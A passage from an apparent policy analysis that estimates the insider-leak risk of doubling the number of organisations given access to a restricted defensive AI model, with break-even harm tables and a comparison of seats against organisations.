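If a mostly defensive tier of 200 organisations has a 3% chance of an insider leak each year, doubling it to 400 similar organisations nearly doubles that chance, to 5.9% (1 − 0.97²). Whether the extra risk of roughly three percentage points is worth accepting depends on how much harm an average leak does beyond what free tools already allow. Multiplying that harm by the added risk and dividing by the 200 newcomers gives the damage each must prevent per year for the expansion to break even.

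| Average extra harm per leak | Added expected harm a year | Needed from each new organisation |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $60,000 | $300 |
| $200 million | $6 million | $30,000 |
| $10 billion | $300 million | $1.5 million |

The first two rows are easy to satisfy. An organisation that would lose $3 million in a break-in reaches $30,000 in expected savings a year by cutting its yearly chance of one by one percentage point. The last row would exclude nearly everyone except the makers of software that millions of people depend on. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

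The 3% also leaves out leaks through members' logins. On its own, the Mythos Preview case supports a central estimate of at most 1.8 such leaks a year. If the newcomers added that many, the amounts in the last column would be about 60 times larger for leaks of the same severity. Most of these leaks would presumably be minor, like the forum group's apparent use of Mythos Preview, so it is fairer to multiply the first row. The required amount in that row would then be about $18,000 from each newcomer.

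Each new member probably adds less benefit as a tier grows. Anthropic began with makers of especially important software, and there are only so many such organisations. But there is no obvious reason for the risk per person to fall in the same way.

Counting organisations can therefore be a misleading way to measure a tier's size. If everyone is equally likely to leak, one testing firm with 75 seats carries the same insider risk as 15 software makers with five seats each. However, the software makers can fix what they find themselves, while the testing firm has to persuade its clients to fix it.
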